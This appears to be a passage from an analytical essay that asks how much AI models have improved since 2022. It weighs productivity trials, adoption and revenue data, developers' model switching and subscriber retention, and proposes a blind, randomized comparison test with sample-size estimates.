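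None of these three studies was a randomized trial, and early adopters of AI may differ from other people or firms in ways the researchers could not correct for. The studies also disagree about some details. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took longer to review but did not need more rounds of revision. All three studies still found that human reviewers struggled to keep up or that review limited what the extra code produced.

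### Adoption and profits in the wider economy

AI has advanced furthest in software. In other fields, many people had hardly begun to use it by late 2026. About a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, although the share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit at all, and that share had not grown.

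AI has improved a lot but left little trace in company accounts, partly because daily users are a minority of employees. Suppose that the 16% of employees who use AI every day get 20% more done and nobody else gains anything. If their work is as valuable as other people's, total output rises by about 3%. If a much better model then doubles their gain to 40%, total output rises by another 3%. Even if AI became twice as useful to its regular users, the effect would therefore be easy to miss among the other things that affect an economy.

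McKinsey's measure is even less sensitive, because it counts a company the same way whether its gain is tiny or large. Profit can also stay flat when AI helps a great deal. If all the firms in an industry can do the same work more cheaply, competition may force them to cut their prices, which passes the benefit to their customers.

Organizations also need time to rearrange their work. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that heavy investment in computers had not obviously improved productivity statistics. Later research cited by He and colleagues found that the computers of the 1970s to 1990s paid off only where firms also changed their procedures, trained people in new skills and let more employees make decisions. The software company in their own study needed ten months to double its output of code changes, even though it employed programmers, gave them unlimited tools and pressed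 for results. A hospital or an insurance firm could take much longer.

Delay, however, can be used to excuse any lack of results. Researchers can test this explanation by checking whether an organization keeps getting more out of the same AI as it adapts. The evidence from that company is mixed. Developers' output rose as they accumulated more AI-written code, which fits the explanation. But when He and colleagues tracked the average gain by time since a developer's first use of AI, it was 1.32 times after three months, 1.27 times after six and 1.41 times after nine, and most of that gain had come in the first month. Heavy use seems to have mattered more than time.

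If adaptation does raise output, the pace of economic change is weak evidence of how much the models improved over the same period. Change could be slow even if the models have improved a lot, and it could speed up in the coming years because companies are still learning to use the models of 2025.

### What revenue can show

People who think progress has been large often point to what customers pay. Revenue has an advantage over survey answers as evidence because customers have to give up money. Investors expect revenue to grow a great deal. They valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press.

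Yet a customer can spend far more on AI without getting proportionally more done, as happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while the number of code changes per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic would see rapid growth in revenue from this customer, but the AI cost of each code change had risen more than tenfold. The higher spending may still have been worthwhile, since $856 is small next to a programmer's monthly pay, but it doesn't show that the tool became twenty times as useful to the company.

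Customers may also buy AI tools because they wrongly believe the tools help them. The programmers in METR's first trial might well have paid for a tool that was slowing them down. An employer that orders its staff to use AI will also spend more on it, whatever the results.

Revenue can just as easily understate progress. Most of ChatGPT's benefit to someone who uses it for free does not appear in OpenAI's sales, and competition can make a better model cheaper than the one it replaces. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating, weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched the best model on Epoch AI's capabilities index. A company's sales can slow because a rival has caught up, even when both companies' models are improving quickly.

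## Comparing older and newer models on the same tasks

METR's two trials could not separate the effect of better models from the effects of new tools and more practice. To isolate the model's effect, researchers have to give an older and a newer model the same tasks and keep everything else the same.

### What changes along with the model

At least five other things tend to change when people move to a new model:

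| What else changes | How it can mislead | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | People credit the model with gains that came from better tools or instructions. | Run both models in the same software. |
| Price | A better answer may not be worth what it costs. | Record the cost of every attempt. |
| Speed | Someone who waits ten minutes for a slightly better answer may lose time overall. | Count the waiting and checking time. |
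| Computing effort | A model does better when its settings let it reason for longer. | Test each model at several settings. |
| The user's skill | Practice improves results even if the model stays the same. | Assign models to people at random. |

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a trial in which people taught themselves a technical subject, some with a language model and some with traditional materials. AI raised average performance, but the gains depended on how well people could draw out, filter and check the model's answers. Neither their grades nor their prior knowledge predicted who would benefit. People who were poor at using AI gained little, and some did worse with it.

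Researchers can keep users' skill out of the comparison by testing models without users. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models this way on tasks meant to measure how much effort people put into online experiments. Within each product tier, such as successive versions of Claude Sonnet, newer models did better than older ones, with one exception. This result supports the benchmark rankings, but it doesn't show how much a person gains from using a newer model.

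### Trials that gave people different models

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, has run the trials that come closest to comparing older and newer models on the same tasks. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali randomly assigned 300 professional translators to use one of 13 models or no AI, and had them complete 1,800 tasks. For every tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, translators finished 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators.

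A second paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), covers more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. All had at least a year's experience and had passed a screening that rejected about 90% of applicants. They were again randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of 13 models, ranging from Llama 2, released in 2023, to GPT-5. The tasks took 26 minutes on average and included analysing a product experiment and evaluating suppliers' contracts. Merali paid $15 for each acceptable result and another $15 if expert graders gave it at least 5 out of 7, so participants had reason to work quickly and well.

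Merali estimates that each year of model progress reduced the time per task by about 8%. At that rate, a task that takes an hour with one model would take 55 minutes with a model released a year later, and 47 minutes with one released three years later. The standard error in the paper implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 15% a year.

Another, less obvious weakness of the estimate is that Merali included the people without AI, about a third of the sample, as if they had used a model from November 2022. The result therefore combines the benefit of a newer model with the benefit of having any model. If every model had come out two years after ChatGPT and cut working time by 15%, working time would appear to fall by about 8% a year, even though no model was better than any other.

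The results for AI users alone are much less certain. In this group, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 6% less time, but the confidence interval ranges from 16% less to 6% more. Training compute is also an imperfect measure of a model's ability because it excludes the compute reasoning models use while answering.

On tasks that involved only analysis and writing, Merali compared the quality of three kinds of work:

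| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| People with AI | About 4.35, with weak and strong models alike |
| The strongest models alone | Over 6 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the grades of models working alone by about half a point, but Merali detected no gain in the grades of people working with AI. People improved the drafts of weaker models but made those of the strongest models worse. They could often have earned the bonus by submitting a strong model's answer unchanged, and Merali does not know why they didn't. The grades for models alone are rough because they come from only 109 answers by 11 models.

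This result partly supports both sides of the dispute. The newer models were much better at these tasks, but people who used them produced no better work than people who used older models. The translators' grades, however, did rise with more capable models, so users sometimes benefit from the improvement.

Merali also compared analytical tasks with what the paper calls agentic tasks, which required several steps with outside tools, such as making a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Having any AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on the analytical tasks but only $0.34 on the agentic ones. Time per task also seemed to fall faster on analytical tasks, by 10.7% for each year of model progress compared with 4.8% on agentic tasks. But the gap nearly disappears, at 10.5% and 9.6%, once Merali adjusts for participants' backgrounds, abilities and experience with AI. The 9.6%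 figure could still be due to chance.

The trial does not measure what agents can do, because participants had only a text chat and operated the spreadsheets and email themselves. It also leaves out programming, where users have reported some of the largest gains. Merali had registered a plan to include software engineers and solicitors, but the paper covers neither. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, a summary of the trial, Merali announces a successor, ECONbench, in which a standing panel of professionals would repeat standardized tasks whenever a major model came out. This would extend the comparison beyond GPT-5.

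### OpenAI's side-by-side answers

In August 2025, when it released GPT-5, OpenAI published a web page called Progress that showed how its models, from GPT-1 onwards, had answered the same prompts. Vaintrob recommends this kind of comparison because readers can see the improvement without a scale or statistics.

OpenAI chose the prompts and was selling the newest model, which weakens the comparison. If a new model is clearly better on 10 out of 100 prompts and no better on the other 90, a page with only those 10 would make progress look spectacular, and a sceptic could fill another page with examples from the 90. Even if every answer were genuine, readers of either page couldn't tell how often they would notice a difference themselves. The comparison also starts with GPT-1, from 2018, so the contrast is much larger than the one in dispute, which concerns models since 2022.

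People who have used several generations of models disagree about how much each one improved. In one online discussion, one participant said the biggest leap was from GPT-1 to GPT-2, another said it was from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and a third thought models had become worse once they began using search and other tools.

### What developers choose

Customers compare models whenever they decide which one to use. Unlike Arena's voters, they also consider price, speed and how the model has worked for them over several weeks.

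Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway through which developers can send requests to many companies' models. In *Teams are moving to new models*, Cawley (2026) reports that models on the gateway have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. For example, the open-weight model GLM 5.2 was among the most used two weeks after its release (Vercel, *AI Gateway Production Index*, 2026).

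Developers evidently expect new models to be better, but how quickly they switch doesn't show how much better the models are. Switching through a gateway takes little work, so even a small improvement or a lower price can justify it. A new model can also spread quickly without being more capable in general. Jev, which Vercel calls the fastest-adopted model in the gateway's history, only picks from a list of predetermined outputs. According to SnipVote's *Jev is Vercel’s fastest-adopted AI model ever* (2026), 35% of Vercel's paying teams used Jev within two weeks, nearly twice the share for Claude Sonnet 5.5, because it was cheap and fast at sorting and filtering.

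Other figures suggest that many developers no longer want the most capable models for most of their work. The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* made that claim in October 2026. Open-weight models handled 31% of all tokens at OpenRouter, another gateway, in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in late November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in August that the six models that handled most of OpenRouter's traffic offered about 77% of the best models' performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5.

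Spending has shifted much less. Closed models, which customers can use only through their developers' services, still received nearly three quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in August 2026 but received only 14% of estimated spending. The other 86% went to closed models for 44% of the tokens, so customers paid nearly eight times as much per token for them. Few would do that unless they expected better results on at least some of their work.

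Token counts also weight agents heavily, because an agent resends its earlier instructions, files and results to the model at every step. On OpenRouter, accounts that behaved like agents made 21% of requests in November but used 79% of tokens. If a developer moved one long, routine job to a cheap model and kept the best model for every difficult question, the best model's share of tokens would still fall sharply.

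OpenRouter found that only a few developers had models that worked well as agents in early 2026, and that open-weight models became good enough later in the year. Customers who switch to these from the most expensive models are getting recent progress at a lower price rather than going back to old models. Their choice is evidence that the best models are better than much of the work requires, which could be true whether progress since 2022 has been small or large.

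### What subscribers choose

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examines card payments by 174 million American consumers. About 2.9% of them were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Depending on the provider, 20% to 45% of customers were still paying it after a year, a lower share than for many other subscriptions. Egan and colleagues conclude that people care much more about having some AI service than about having a particular one.

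This finding is weak evidence about whether people prefer older models. Someone who has paid for ChatGPT since 2023 has stayed with one provider but used many models, because OpenAI kept replacing them. Someone who left for Claude probably moved to a newer model too. Both choices would make sense whether all the providers were improving quickly at about the same pace or none were improving at all.

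Many of those who leave may only have been trying the service. Kitson (2026), in *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%*, puts OpenAI's retention at 77% after one month, 55% after six and about 45% after a year. Nearly 60% of the new customers who stayed beyond the first month were thus still paying after a year. Existing subscribers are more likely to stay. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT in December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those without a Claude subscription were still paying for ChatGPT, compared with 72.5% of those who had one, though YipitData may have missed some cancellations. Bank data in CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* also suggest that customers are becoming more likely to stay.

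According to Kitson, when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the share of the rival's customers who start paying the company with the new model rises by about 25%. For example, if 2% normally did so in a month, 2.5% would after a release. Some customers clearly respond to new models, but most do not switch.

Even this response may be partly due to publicity. Anthropic's paying customers tripled between January and April 2026, a period that included the release of Claude 4.6, but eMarketer's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) also attributes the growth to viral marketing and Anthropic's public dispute with the US Department of Defense.

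### How to design a better test

Merali's trials assigned models at random but used short tasks written for the experiment. Customers choose models for their own work, but nothing about their choice is random. Epoch AI repeats realistic tasks, though only 11 of them. A test that combined the strengths of all three could work like this:

1. Draw tasks at random from people's actual requests, with their permission. Add work they did without AI, since people stop asking for things that models used to get wrong.
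2. Sort the tasks by difficulty before any model attempts them, for instance by how long a skilled person would need.
3. Give every task to a leading model from each year since 2023, using the same harness and allowing several tries.
4. Remove the models' names and have people who know the work compare the results in pairs. Ask them which result is better and whether they would actually use it.
5. Record the cost of each result and the time that people spend waiting, checking and correcting.

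OpenAI's GDPval already uses blind comparisons like those in the fourth step, but its tasks are self-contained, which makes them less realistic, according to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*. Tasks from actual use would need to include their original files and background, and judges would need enough time to run a program or check a reference.

Using one harness for all the models is harder than it sounds, because a harness built for agents may confuse a model from 2023, while a simple chat window would hide much of what a model from 2026 can do. The test should therefore use both. These invented success rates show what could happen:

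| | Simple chat window | Agent harness |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 model | 20% | 25% |
| 2026 model | 40% | 70% |

The newer model adds 20 percentage points in the chat window and 45 in the harness, so someone who uses only the chat window would correctly report much less progress than someone who works with agents. Of the total gain of 50 points, at least 20 come from the model and at least 5 from the harness. The other 25 appear only when the newer model and the harness are combined, so they can't be divided fairly between them.

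A separate part of the test should randomly assign people one of the models, without telling them which, and measure the work they produce with it, because Merali's results suggest that a model can get much better at doing tasks alone while its users' work stays the same.

### How many comparisons the test needs

Suppose that judges really prefer the newer model's result in a share *p* of cases. The number of comparisons that gives an 80% chance of detecting this preference, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

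n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. The number grows quickly as the preference gets closer to an even split:

| Share preferring the newer model | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52.5% | About 3,140 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 194 |
| 70% | About 47 |
| 80% | About 20 |

These figures assume that there are no ties and that every comparison uses a different task, so ten people judging the same two answers would not count as ten comparisons. Each level of difficulty also needs its own sample. Four models, one for each year from 2023 to 2026, give three yearly steps, and testing each step at three levels of difficulty requires nine samples. Detecting a 55% preference in every sample would take about 7,000 tasks in total. If judges preferred the 2026 model to the 2023 model 70% of the time at every level, about 140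 tasks in total would be enough to show it, far fewer than any single step would need.

### Which results would support each side

The case that gains have been small would be strong if judges preferred the 2026 model to the 2023 one only about 55% of the time on tasks from ordinary use, including the middling ones, and if the share of results they would use had barely risen. The trial with users would also have to show that the newer model saved them little time and didn't improve their work.

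The case for large gains would require that judges prefer the newer model at least 70% of the time, on middling tasks as well as hard ones, and that the share of usable results clearly rise. Preference alone would not be enough, since judges might consistently choose the better of two useless reports. The gains would also have to remain after counting the cost and the time spent on corrections.

Older and newer models would probably perform about equally on easy tasks and differ greatly on hard ones. The two sides could then agree on the results and still disagree about how much each kind of task matters. Reporting results separately for each difficulty level, along with that level's share of people's actual requests, would let readers apply their own weights. Both sides should agree on what counts as a large gain before seeing the results, so that nobody can redefine it afterward.

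Comparing old and new models on the same tasks becomes harder every year because companies withdraw old models, and outsiders can't give new tasks to a closed model that is no longer offered. Open-weight models from 2023, such as Llama 2, remain available, but they were weaker than GPT-4, so using them as the baseline would make later progress look larger than it was. Researchers could preserve part of the comparison by giving a large, secret set of tasks to every leading model when it comes out and saving the answers for later judges. But saved answers can't show how an old model would have responded to a follow-up question or worked in a harness built later.
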